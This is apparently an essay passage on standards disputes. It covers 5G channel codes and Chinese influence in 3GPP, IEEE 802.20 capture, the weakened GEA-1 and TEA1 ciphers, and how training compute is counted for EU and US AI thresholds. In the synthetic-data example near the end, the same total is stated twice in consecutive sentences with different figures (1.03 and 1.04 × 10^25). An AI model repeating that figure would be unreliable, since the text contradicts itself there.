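By the time work on 5G began, every large equipment maker and operator was already in 3GPP, and no rival body was preparing an alternative. Chinese firms also had more to lose from a split than in 2000, because Huawei and ZTE sold networks around the world and would have lost foreign customers under a China-only standard. A company that wanted its own technology in 5G could instead try to get it into part of the common standard.

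The best-known contest of this kind was over channel codes. A radio link corrupts some of the bits it carries, so the sender adds extra bits that let the receiver find and correct the errors. The code determines which bits to add, and affects how fast a phone can decode data and how much power that takes.

A low-density parity-check (LDPC) code uses many small checks. To send the data bits 1, 0, 1, for example, a sender could add three check bits and set each so that its group contains an even number of 1s. The first check covers the first and second data bits, the second covers the second and third, and the third covers the first and third. The check bits are 1, 1 and 0. If the first data bit arrives as 0, the first and third groups have an odd number of 1s. Only the first data bit belongs to both groups, so the receiver flips it back. Real LDPC codes do this with thousands of bits, and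 a chip can run many of the checks at once.

Polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan published in 2009, work differently. Suppose a channel loses half the bits at random. The sender has two bits, *u* and *v*, and transmits *v* along with a combined bit that is 1 if *u* and *v* differ and 0 if they match. The receiver can work out *u* only if both transmissions arrive, which has a 25 per cent chance. If it already knows *u*, it can work out *v* from either transmission, so the chance is 75 per cent. Repeating the step with four bits gives chances of about 6, 44, 56 and 94 per cent. After many repetitions, almost every bit position is either very reliable or nearly useless. The sender puts data in the reliable positions and fills the others with values the receiver knows in advance.

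The 3GPP group responsible for the radio layer discussed the codes at five meetings in 2016. In August, companies did not divide along national lines. Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia and Intel backed LDPC for data, as did the Chinese companies ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. Ericsson, LG and Orange wanted to keep the turbo codes of 3G and 4G and add LDPC for the highest speeds. Huawei backed polar codes, with support from China Mobile and China Unicom but also from Deutsche Telekom, Telecom Italia and Vodafone.

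The technical arguments were close enough that several options remained viable. At the October meeting in Lisbon, *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (AccelerComm, Ericsson and others, 2016) warned that polar codes carried significant risk because nobody had yet used them commercially, and it also raised concerns about flexible LDPC designs. Some of these companies favoured turbo codes, so they had a reason to stress the risks of both newer options. Opponents of turbo codes replied that using them to decode large blocks at 5G speeds would require impractically complex chips.

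In Lisbon, the group chose LDPC for large data blocks. In Reno in November, it extended LDPC to all mobile broadband data and chose polar codes for control signals, the short messages that tell a phone when to transmit and whether its data arrived. A participant recorded the result the next day in a comment on the 3G4G Blog (2016).

The division made technical sense. LDPC suits large blocks at very high speeds, while polar codes do well on short ones, and Huawei had reported decoding an 80-bit block in 1.7 microseconds. 4G had also used different codes for data and control. The compromise held commercially too. A phone needs both codes to connect, so neither camp could drop the other's, and owners of essential patents on either side could expect licence fees or cross-licences.

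National loyalty did enter the dispute. A Chinese blog post, *华为主推的Polar Code提案内容*, lists ZTE, Xiaomi and Oppo among the supporters of Huawei's proposal in Reno, although all three had backed LDPC for data in August. They may have sided with Huawei out of national loyalty, or they may have preferred polar codes for the part that was still undecided. Lenovo had supported Qualcomm's design and was criticized in China as unpatriotic, according to a speaker quoted by Defense One (2021). Its co-founder then wrote that Chinese companies should be united. But the public outcry came in 2018, well after 3GPP had chosen the codes, so it could not have affected that choice. It may have made Chinese companies more careful about opposing Huawei since.

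### Do Chinese companies control 3GPP?

CircleID's *China* (2018) discusses the claim that China now leads 3GPP. It quotes a Chinese report that gives Chinese participants more than 23 per cent of the voting power, 30 per cent of the contributions and 40 per cent of the lead projects. These are large shares, but 3GPP normally works by consensus, and a formal vote needs 71 per cent to pass. Even if the Chinese participants all voted together, they would need other members' votes to pass or block a proposal, and in August 2016 they did not agree among themselves.

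Figures for contributions, the documents that companies submit to meetings, look more impressive. *ABI Research* (2023), on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, reproduces a market research firm's counts for 5G.

| Company | Contributions | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 43,753 | 15,266 | 35% |
| Ericsson | 36,375 | 11,601 | 32% |
| Nokia | 23,112 | 7,553 | 33% |
| Qualcomm | 18,471 | 5,523 | 30% |
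| Samsung | 16,464 | 3,548 | 22% |
| ZTE | 15,291 | 3,415 | 22% |

Four of the eleven organisations on the full list are Chinese (Huawei, ZTE, Vivo and the research academy CATT), and together they account for about 39 per cent of the list's approved contributions. ABI warns that counting contributions is not enough to identify the leaders. A contribution may propose a new radio technique or correct a typing error. Rankings also depend on who does the counting. An earlier study by Strategy Analytics put Huawei first for contributions, Ericsson first for committee chairs and Nokia first for approval rate, according to EU Reporter's *Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia lead in 5G contributions* (2020).

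Committee posts matter because a chair runs the discussion and judges when the group has reached consensus. SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, counted 20 chairs and vice-chairs from Chinese organisations in October 2021, against 12 from American and 7 from South Korean ones. China's share of the posts had risen from 19 per cent in 2017 to 36 per cent, roughly in line with the volume of Chinese technical work. Samsung held more posts than any other company, with seven to Huawei's six. An Intel engineer holds one of the senior posts, as chair of the plenary group for services and system architecture, according to *3GPP Release 20* (Jain and Chen, 2026).

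*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* reports that American officials worry more specifically that chairs with ties to Huawei could help pass standards that put US companies at a disadvantage. Showing that this has happened would require finding a decision in which a chair ignored sustained objections or suppressed a better proposal. The number of chairs cannot show it, and the coding decision is evidence against it, since the most active contributor did not get its preferred code for data.

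Patent counts have a similar weakness, since companies declare their own patents essential and nobody checks these claims. An essential patent also earns royalties but gives its owner no say in what the next standard contains.

ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank, looked at posts, contributions and patents together and found no reason for drastic changes in US policy. It did not dismiss unfair tactics by Chinese participants, but argued that a heavier American government presence could encourage more of them or push China to set up its own standards bodies. LeidenAsiaCentre's *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2021) likewise observes that the risks are often more asserted than shown. The evidence points to strong Chinese influence, most of it Huawei's, but well short of control. However, Chinese operators are the largest buyers of network equipment, and CircleID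 suggests that foreign suppliers dare not oppose them. Counts of votes or posts would not reveal that kind of pressure.

### American restrictions and the standards meetings

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List, which bars companies from supplying listed organisations with American goods, software or technology without a licence. The ban covered technology that engineers might disclose while working on a standard, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *US Commerce Department Revises Export Controls on Huawei* (2020). Published documents were generally outside the controls, but much of the work happens in drafting sessions and private conversations, where an American engineer who answered a Huawei colleague's technical question might have broken the law.

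Some American companies therefore held back in meetings that Huawei attended. Huawei faced no such limit, so the controls against it weakened its American competitors in those meetings. In June 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020), the office that runs the controls, allowed companies to release certain technology to Huawei without a licence if the purpose was to develop a standard in a recognised body. It said that American technological leadership required that US proposals get full consideration.

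The fix was only partial. HSToday reports that companies told the bureau they were still unsure how to deal with other listed organisations, and a second rule in September 2022 extended the exemption beyond Huawei. Undoing the side effect, which nobody seems to have intended, had taken more than three years. We have no good measure of what American firms failed to contribute during that time, and 5G remained a single standard.

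### New IP and the choice of forum

A dispute over internet standards was more about who would decide on a design than about the design itself. Most of the internet's core protocols come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers take part as individuals and governments have no vote. In September 2019 Huawei, with support from China Mobile, China Unicom and a Chinese government institute, proposed that the ITU begin work on a "New IP", a redesign of the Internet Protocol, which addresses and routes data. The proposal would have moved the work to a body where governments vote.

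Huawei argued that future services would need more than the existing protocol could offer. Remote surgery, for example, needs data to arrive on time, which the ordinary internet does not guarantee. The Internet Society (2020), a non-profit that supports the IETF, replied that engineers should first establish what such services need, then extend existing protocols in the bodies responsible for them. It argued that a whole new system would probably produce several networks that could not work together. Hogewoning, writing for the organisation that allocates internet addresses in Europe, judged that the long-term aim was to replace the current internet, though the proposal did not say so. Both critics belong to the institutions that New IP would have bypassed, but their point about compatibility does not depend on that.

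The supporters renamed the plan "Future Vertical Communications Networks" in July 2020, according to Badran (2022), in *Internet Evolution Approaches*. NANOG's *Proposals at ITU-T for Internet Evolution Raise Serious Concerns; According to ISOC* reports that in December two ITU study groups declined to take up the work and stopped discussing it until at least March 2022. The DNS Research Federation's *Standards* found that supporters then split the plan into smaller parts and submitted these under other names, as late as July 2022. A part may deserve approval on its own merits despite its origin, but delegates who see only one part at a time may miss the combined effect.

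### 6G in 2026

6G is following the same route as 5G so far. An ITU working party finalised the minimum technical requirements on 12 February 2026, according to RCR Wireless News' *ZTE outlines 6G strategy and unveils GigaMIMO* (2026). In Singapore in June, 3GPP agreed a timetable for Release 21, its first set of 6G specifications. Qualcomm (2026) lists March 2027 as the date for approving the main radio project and March 2029 for completion. Commercial networks could follow around 2030.

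The liveliest technical dispute is over the 6G core network, which connects the radio masts to the internet and keeps track of subscribers. At an August meeting in Prague, engineers grouped the proposals into three architectures, which differ in where they put AI functions and whether they redesign the signalling between phone and network. Báo Mới's *Tiêu chuẩn 6G toàn cầu trước nguy cơ chia rẽ* reports that the research firm Omdia sees a risk of divided standards. Seventeen large operators have asked for one common architecture and an affordable upgrade path, since many have not yet earned back their spending on 5G. Because these operators are the customers, three separate 6G cores are unlikely, though 3GPP could still produce one standard with many costly options.

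Governments are also organising earlier than they did for 5G. In July 2026 the US announced a 6G partnership with 24 countries, which Semafor's *US looks to allies to prepare for 6G* (2026) describes as an effort to keep China from dominating the technology. The partnership had 27 members by October, according to *Commerce Official Dabbar Says Allies Must Coordinate on 6G Equipment* (Keith, 2026). The members plan common standards for equipment security, software and applications, so that smaller suppliers can combine their products and compete with Huawei's complete systems. An analyst quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt at containment (*US' reported 6G 'small circle' unlikely to curb China's progress*, 2026). In November a Chinese industry group and its partners issued a declaration in Shanghai calling for unified global standards.

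Neither side has proposed a separate radio standard. Allied security rules could still divide the equipment market, because a Chinese base station that follows every 3GPP specification might be barred from an allied network. Many countries already exclude Huawei from their 5G networks on security grounds, though phones from those countries still work in China.

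## Capture in telecommunications standards: a suspended IEEE group and weakened ciphers

In the fights over WAPI and the 5G codes, everyone knew who backed which design. When people hide that information, it is harder to detect capture, the bending of a standard to serve one party's interest against the standard's purpose. The chair of one IEEE group disclosed that he was a Qualcomm consultant only after members had twice voted for Qualcomm's proposal. ETSI kept the designs of two ciphers secret, and both were much weaker than their key lengths implied.

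### The dispute in 802.20

In December 2002, IEEE approved the 802.20 project to bring broadband to vehicles travelling at up to 250 kilometres an hour. Members of the working group voted as individuals. The group had achieved little by October 2005, when Qualcomm submitted a design that it later merged with one from Kyocera. Intel and Motorola backed a competing technology, Mobile WiMAX, and stood to lose if 802.20 succeeded.

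The first complaint was about a deadline. On the last day of a meeting in September 2005, the chair, Jerry Upton, presented a revised procedure for choosing a technology. Any proposal with less than 35 per cent support would drop out, and a new clause required the first such vote to take place at the first session on proposals. That left companies five weeks to prepare, when the complainants had expected six months. The group approved the procedure by 25 votes to 1, and in November it voted 49 to 18 against a motion to allow more time.

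Two Motorola employees and a consultant appealed. A panel rejected two of their three objections but agreed that Upton had not fully and fairly disclosed the changes, according to IEEE 802's *IEEE LMSC Appeal Panel Decision* (2006). It also found that members should have had the document for four hours of meeting time before they voted. Upton appealed and lost. The second panel, in IEEE (2006), found that he had given the group "incorrect or misleading information" immediately before the vote. Neither panel found that he had intended to deceive. Both also faulted the complainants for doing little work on a proposal of their own in the months after the meeting. The first panel therefore refused to restart the selection and only let them submit a late proposal.

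The more serious allegation came in January 2006, when an Intel engineer claimed that 20 or more consultants were voting improperly as a bloc, according to Urgent Communications' *A Battle Royale* (2006). *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard*, from the same publication, put Qualcomm's share of the votes at between two-thirds and three-quarters. A company with two-thirds of the votes could eliminate every rival proposal by holding it below 35 per cent, and one with three-quarters could also adopt its own, because the final choice needed 75 per cent. The November vote is consistent with a bloc of that size, but Kyocera and others had their own reasons to oppose a delay.

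A trade publication's estimate is weak evidence, but IEEE's own review was consistent with it. In May 2006 Steve Mills, who chaired the IEEE Standards Association's Standards Board, told members in a memo that the board was concerned that disclosures of affiliation were "materially incomplete" and that the group "has become dominated". *Update on IEEE 802.20* (Mills, 2006) repeats the memo. Upton disclosed his consultancy in June. On 8 June the board suspended the group until October, and *Status of 802.20* (Mills, 2006) cited three pending appeals, a lack of transparency and possible dominance.

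Qualcomm also accused Intel and Motorola of stalling a competitor to WiMAX, and Urgent Communications reports that people from the WiMAX group had begun to attend 802.20 meetings "in droves". Intel's engineers also lost an appeal against Upton's opening of a ballot on the draft, because he had broken none of the rules they cited. IEEE did not rule on whether the WiMAX companies were obstructing the work, but it told the group's new supervisors to watch for members who deliberately blocked a standard as well as those who tried to force one through.

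### Disclosure, new officers and one vote per organisation

The board announced its remedy in September 2006. It replaced all the officers and dissolved the balloting groups, but let members keep the existing draft, according to Government Technology's *IEEE-SA Adopts Plan to Move 802.20 Broadband Wireless Standard Forward*. At each meeting, participants had to name anyone who had directly or indirectly requested, paid for or sponsored their attendance. Naming an employer was not enough, because a self-employed consultant could do that truthfully without revealing a client.

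Members of the executive committee overseeing 802.20 also had conflicts of interest. When the committee asked its members to declare their interests, seven stepped aside or were required to, according to IEEE 802's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest*.

IEEE's *802.20 Declarations of Affiliation* lists about 195 people. Of these, 23 were Qualcomm employees, and another ten, including Upton, named Qualcomm as an affiliation but did not work for it. Together they made up about a sixth of the list, far below the press estimate of Qualcomm's votes, but the two figures are hard to compare because the list may include newcomers who had not yet earned a vote. Qualcomm was not the only company with consultants in the group, since one of the three people who had appealed against Upton worked for a consultancy and named Motorola. Several other consultants named only their own firms, and readers can't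 tell from the list whether those declarations were complete.

Disclosure and new officers did not settle the matter, and in July 2007 the supervisors gave each organisation a single vote. Paul Nikolich, who chaired the executive committee, said that concerns about dominance had continued despite the reorganisation. Microwave Journal's *IEEE modifies balloting procedures in IEEE 802.20* reports that the next vote, to send the draft to a formal ballot, was unanimous among those who voted. Greenspan's *Voting Members of 802.20* lists 16 voters, with one vote each for Qualcomm, Motorola, Ericsson and two universities. Intel was no longer among them.

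Voting by organisation also has a weakness, because a company that can no longer send twenty people to vote can try to sponsor twenty small organisations instead. The supervisors therefore decided for themselves which organisations counted as separate, using the declarations and any other information they had.

The Standards Board approved 802.20 in June 2008 by 14–0, with two abstentions. By then Verizon had chosen LTE, and in November Qualcomm gave up its other fourth-generation design. In *Status of 802.20 standards*, Gilb found no new work after 2010 and asked colleagues whether anyone still built products to the standard. IEEE withdrew it in May 2018 and disbanded the group. The remedy had led to a standard the group's members could agree on, but few customers wanted it. The suspension lasted only about five months, so it can hardly explain that failure on its own.

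### Two weakened ciphers

A cipher scrambles data with a secret key. An attacker who knows how the cipher works can always try every key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 64-bit key has 17 million times as many. But the key length gives only the maximum strength. If a design flaw lets an attacker recover a 64-bit key with the effort of trying a trillion keys, the cipher has an effective strength of 40 bits.

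One such cipher was GEA-1, which encrypted data between phones and masts on GPRS, GSM's data service. ETSI's designers developed it in the late 1990s, and its workings stayed secret until an anonymous source gave them to a group of academic researchers. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, found that its 64-bit key offered only 40-bit security. The weakness came from an interaction between two parts of the design, and they judged it very unlikely to have happened by chance. According to France-IX, a French internet exchange, they also built comparable ciphers, which were stronger than the original.

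ETSI then confirmed that the weakness was deliberate and explained that export regulations had not allowed stronger encryption. National rules of the period set a limit at the same strength. One exempted ciphers from authorisation for use and import if an attacker could try every key in about a trillion attempts. ETSI also said that governments had eased the controls by the time it designed the successor, GEA-2. Beierle and colleagues broke that cipher too, though with more difficulty, and it also provided less than 64 bits of security.

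The second cipher, TEA1, belongs to TETRA, a European radio standard that police and emergency services use in many countries. A Philips subsidiary in the Netherlands designed TEA1 in 1996 and 1997 for ETSI's group of encryption experts. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of encryption, reports that the cipher reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits. One of the developers said that export approval required this and that it was plain to see in the code, but the code was secret, so only people with access to it could see the reduction.

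*All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) was the first detailed public analysis of TETRA's security. The three researchers, who work for the Dutch security company Midnight Blue, recovered a TEA1 key in about a minute on an ordinary laptop.

| Cipher | Nominal key | Effective strength | Reduction in possible keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEA-1 | 64 bits | 40 bits | 17 million times |
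| TEA1 | 80 bits | 32 bits | 280 trillion times |
| TEA4 | 80 bits | 56 bits | 17 million times |

TEA4, another TETRA cipher, was for commercial users outside Europe, but few seem to have adopted it, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*.

ETSI replied that the findings about TEA1 "do not relate to any backdoors". It said that it had written the standards with national security agencies and that export rules determined the strength of the encryption. In *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, Schneier (2023) answered that this was the definition of a backdoor. ETSI also maintained that 32 bits had been appropriate in the late 1990s, so the researchers ran their attack on a 1998 laptop and broke the cipher there too.

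Who knew about the weakness matters more than whether it should be called a "backdoor". Export law can explain why ETSI weakened the cipher, since a stronger one might not have reached foreign buyers at all, but it does not explain why customers should have believed that they were getting 80 bits. A buyer who knew that TEA1 offered 32 bits could have added another layer of encryption or bought a different system. Governments that wanted to listen in were the obvious beneficiaries, and the weakness harmed users who needed the confidentiality that the standard was meant to provide.

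Some of those users were in Europe. Zetter points out in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that pipelines, railways, airports and electricity grids used TEA1. The stronger TEA2 was available only to European public safety authorities, so a European grid operator could not switch to it. ETSI's representative suggested TEA3 for states considered eligible, which again left the decision to export authorities.

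### Commercial stakes and delay

The 802.20 dispute was unusually bitter, but similar conflicts have slowed other committees. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012) models committee bargaining and tests the model on data from the IETF, the body behind the internet's core protocols. The IETF's output of standards slowed between 1993 and 2003, which Simcoe links to disputes over who would gain from each standard as the internet became commercial. Companies with competing products each have a reason to hold out for their own protocol, while engineers with nothing to sell can accept any that works. The finding doesn't establish whether the companies that held out got worse standards adopted.

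Delay can even help a group choose the better standard. Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model consensus as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. If the side with the better proposal expects to gain more from winning, it will wait longer, so the better proposal tends to win. As an invented example, suppose a good standard is worth 100 and a poor one 60. A coin toss yields 80 on average, without delay. A war of attrition that always picks the good standard yields 100 minus the value lost to delay, so it beats the coin toss only if that loss is below 20. Farrell and Simcoe find that a neutral person who breaks deadlocks can improve on both methods, even without knowing which proposal is better.

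Influence is harder to measure than delay. The study of 3G patents by Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari comes closest to measuring influence, but either expertise or manipulation could explain its results.

Expertise is also the best argument for heavy industry participation, which critics of European AI standards committees complain about too. Most people who know how to build mobile networks work for companies that sell them, and 802.20 had been idle for two years before Qualcomm took an interest. Excluding Qualcomm's engineers would have left the group without a workable design. The argument that 802.20 was captured therefore has to rest on the undisclosed affiliations and the misleading statement before a vote, both of which IEEE could have addressed without excluding the engineers.

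### Which safeguards worked

Disclosure was necessary in 802.20 because nobody can limit a company's votes without knowing who votes on its behalf. Disclosure alone did little, since a company with a majority can declare all its voters and still win. The limit on block voting had more effect, and it was tested again in a later case.

In June 2016 the engineer Graham Smith complained about the group writing 802.11ax, the version of Wi-Fi now sold as Wi-Fi 6. He had spent more than two years promoting a way for neighbouring networks to share radio channels. Informal polls had favoured his idea by 17 to 6 and 19 to 9, short of the required 75 per cent. Then, in September 2015, two proposals, each with more than 100 authors, passed by 38 to 1 and 39 to 0. Many of the authors' companies belonged to DensiFi, a private group that met outside IEEE.

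For *802.11ax dominance complaint*, Stanley, Montemurro and Gilb (2016) confirmed Smith's vote counts from the minutes and interviewed 13 members. The minutes also contained evidence against dominance. An earlier version of one mass-authored proposal had failed 28 to 11, and a proposal from a single Ericsson engineer, similar to Smith's, had passed 24 to 0. IEEE nevertheless found evidence of dominance that November and ruled that everyone affiliated with DensiFi's members would share a single vote until DensiFi changed how it operated.

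The companies all left DensiFi and got their individual votes back. In the next ballot the draft won 145 votes to 106, too few to pass, and drew about 7,000 comments (Nikolich, 2017, *November 2016 IEEE 802 Executive Committee 802.11ax remedial action*). One would expect this result if the companies had stopped voting together, although a ballot can also fail because the draft is poor. By May members had resolved some of the disputes that were stuck when Smith complained. The remedy came five months after the complaint, compared with a year and a half between the Intel engineer's allegation and the voting change in 802.20. The remedy also stopped applying to a company as soon as it left the private group, which gave each company a reason to leave quickly.

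Voting rules would not have protected users from the weakened ciphers. ETSI's own experts evaluated TEA1 before ETSI adopted it, and the specification they worked from included the reduced key. Users needed reviewers who were free to publish their findings, but secrecy prevented such reviews for more than twenty years.

ETSI has since changed course. It introduced three new TETRA ciphers with 192-bit keys in 2022 and made them public in 2024. *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3* (2025), an outside analysis, found an unexpected structure in the part of the older TEA3 that handles the key. It also describes one of the new ciphers, TEA7, as obviously weakened. Publication has therefore not ended the weakening of ciphers, but buyers can now find out that a cipher is weak before signing a contract. A cipher can be public because its security should depend only on the key. Whether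 to publish the criteria for testing AI models is a harder question, because a developer could train a model to pass a published test.

Outside testing came too late to protect most GEA-1 users. ETSI barred the cipher from mobile networks in 2013, but many devices released years later still supported it, according to XDA Developers' *Report insinuates that early mobile data networks were deliberately backdoored*. Testing one part of a system also reveals little about the rest. TETRA users could add end-to-end encryption, which keeps a message scrambled from one radio to another. Schneier's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* reports that when the Midnight Blue researchers examined a product based on an ETSI-endorsed solution, they found that it cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits.

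## Counting training compute: the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds

Several AI laws rely on a single number, a model's training compute, which can vary a good deal depending on how the developer counts it and what the developer leaves out. Buyers of TETRA radios had a similar problem when they relied on key length, which overstated the strength of the cipher.

### Where the lines are

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which the Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or make images or video from text. California, New York and Illinois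 set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

| Place | Threshold | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^23 | The model normally counts as general-purpose |
| EU | 10^25 | The Act presumes systemic risk |
| EU, for a company modifying another's model | One-third of the original model's training compute | The modifier takes on a provider's duties |
| California, New York, Illinois | 10^26 | The model counts as a frontier model |

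To set the lower European threshold, the European Commission estimated the compute used to train eight unnamed models, most of them with between 600 million and 4 billion parameters. A model with 3.8 billion parameters fell below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22, while one with 600 million exceeded it, at 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer had trained it on about eleven times as much text. After a public consultation, the Commission raised the threshold from its first proposal, on the grounds that the models below 10^23 in its original sample were academic or non-profit research projects.

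Neither European threshold is absolute. A system trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. A provider above 10^25 can argue for an exemption, for instance by submitting test scores to show that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission will not accept safety measures as a reason for exemption, because it believes a model with safeguards still poses the underlying risk. It can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk.

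California adds a revenue threshold. A developer that exceeds 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish its plans for managing catastrophic risks, while one that exceeds only the compute threshold has lighter duties, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

### Two ways to count

The parameter method works from the model's design. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working back through the model to find out how to adjust every parameter takes about four more. So:

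training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The hardware method works from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always below 100 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Meta published the inputs for both methods for Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the parameter method gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also reported about 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. The European Commission puts the H100's peak speed at 989 trillion operations per second in one of its examples. At that speed for all those hours, the chips would have performed about 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

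| Method | Result (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Hardware, 40% utilisation | 4.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Hardware, 50% utilisation | 5.5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Hardware, full peak speed | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The model exceeds the European 10^25 threshold by every method of counting. It exceeds the American 10^26 threshold only if the developer assumes that the chips ran at peak speed the whole time, which is unrealistic. But *Measuring Training Compute*, a set of principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, makes the same assumption. It describes the hardware method as chip-days multiplied by peak speed and accepts it alongside the parameter method. The Forum suggests the hardware method mainly for a first estimate, where an overestimate does little harm because the developer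 can follow up with a more careful count. California's law doesn't prescribe a method.

The two methods agree fairly well after a realistic allowance for the time chips spend waiting. They would match at a utilisation of about 35 per cent. At 40 per cent, the hardware figure is 16 per cent higher, perhaps because some of the chip hours went on restarts or on work outside the main run.

The parameter method can overstate training compute for mixtures of experts, which include many recent models and pass each token through only some of their parameters. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion for each token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying by all the parameters gives 9 × 10^25 operations, above the European threshold of 10^25, but the correct figure counts only the parameters in use and is 4.5 × 10^24, below the threshold. The European Commission offers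 this method only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for each token, and tells other developers to work out the operations in each pass.

The shortcut also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of text a model handles at once. The Commission allows this for "large" models, meaning those with many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input, which nearly every language model has. The Commission seems to have misstated the condition, because the 2020 scaling laws paper it cites applies the test to a model's internal width, which is far smaller than its parameter count. The formula could therefore undercount compute by a meaningful amount for a small model trained on very long texts.

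Under the European rules, developers must estimate training compute before the main training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25. They report the figure to two significant digits, but it need only be accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 for a model that used 1.04 × 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum is stricter about one source of error, accepting simplifications in the calculation only if together they change the total by less than 5 per cent.

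### What counts as training

Developers also have to decide which operations belong in the total. The European Commission addressed this in the annex to its guidelines, with advice from outside experts. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them unless the EU's Court of Justice reads the Act differently. Four of the experts set out their own view in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers should by default include all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of a released model, and exclude items only by clear criteria.

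The Commission starts with a wider rule, that developers count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and then lists exceptions. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, has a single sentence on counting compute, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces.

| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
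| Less precise operations | Count the same | Count the same | Integer and floating-point both count |
| Recomputation to save memory | Excluded | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Discarded branches and failed experiments | Excluded if only people learn from them | Discarded branches excluded | Not mentioned |
| Making synthetic data | Included if the data is private | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Fine-tuning by the same developer | Included | No explicit rule; report only the best variant in a set period | Included, with reinforcement learning |
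| Training the "teacher" in distillation | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Precision is the easiest of these to settle. Chips can work faster with shorter, less exact numbers, and an H100 handles about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If a regulator counted an 8-bit operation as half an operation, developers could halve their totals by switching to 8-bit, with little loss of capability. The Frontier Model Forum recommends counting all operations equally, although its members would have benefited from counting 8-bit operations as half.

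It is also right to exclude recomputation. The backward half of each training step needs intermediate results from the forward half. A developer short of memory can discard these results and calculate them again, which takes up to two extra operations on top of the usual six and doesn't make the model more capable. The exclusion is difficult to apply in practice because the hardware method counts the repeated work like any other. A developer who forgot to subtract it could report nearly 1.1 × 10^25 operations for a model with a true count of 8 × 10^24.

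Excluding discarded branches is more convenient for large developers, who can afford the most experiments. A company might use 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train the version it releases and twice that on versions it abandons, and report only the 9 × 10^24. The Frontier Model Forum argues that nothing from the abandoned versions is explicitly part of the final model. That is a fair reason if the count is meant to predict what the model can do. But the exclusion makes the count a poor guide to the developer's resources, and the abandoned experiments may have taught its engineers how to get more out of the final run.

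The European Commission makes a similar exception for compute used in research that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". AI agents do a growing share of that research. The wording leaves it unclear whether a developer may exclude the compute when an agent runs the experiment, draws the lesson and rewrites the training code.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is training material generated by a model. Under the Commission's rule, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. This rule can decide whether the law applies. For example, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose half a trillion of those tokens are the best tenth of 5 trillion that the developer generated with a 405-billion-parameter model.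 Generating each token takes only the two forward operations per parameter, so generating all 5 trillion took 2 × 405 billion × 5 trillion, or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That brings the total to about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the 10^25 threshold.

The total is about 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. If the developer had to count only the tokens it kept, the total would be 6.7 × 10^24. The Frontier Model Forum has no rule on synthetic data, so a member following its principles could reasonably report 6.3 × 10^24.

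Under the European rule, developers need not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. The developer in the example could therefore get below the threshold by publishing its data, though this would give competitors the same material. That will deter most companies, but one that already releases its data openly would benefit from the exemption.

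Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The European Commission excludes the teacher's training compute from the student's total. If the 405-billion-parameter model in the example were the teacher, none of its 3.8 × 10^25 operations would count towards the student, even though the student may owe much of its ability to the teacher. This favours any company with access to a strong teacher, including one that distils a competitor's model through its public service. Including the teacher's compute would class almost every student of a large model as a systemic risk, however weak the student. But excluding it makes a distilled model's compute figure only a loose guide to what the model can do.

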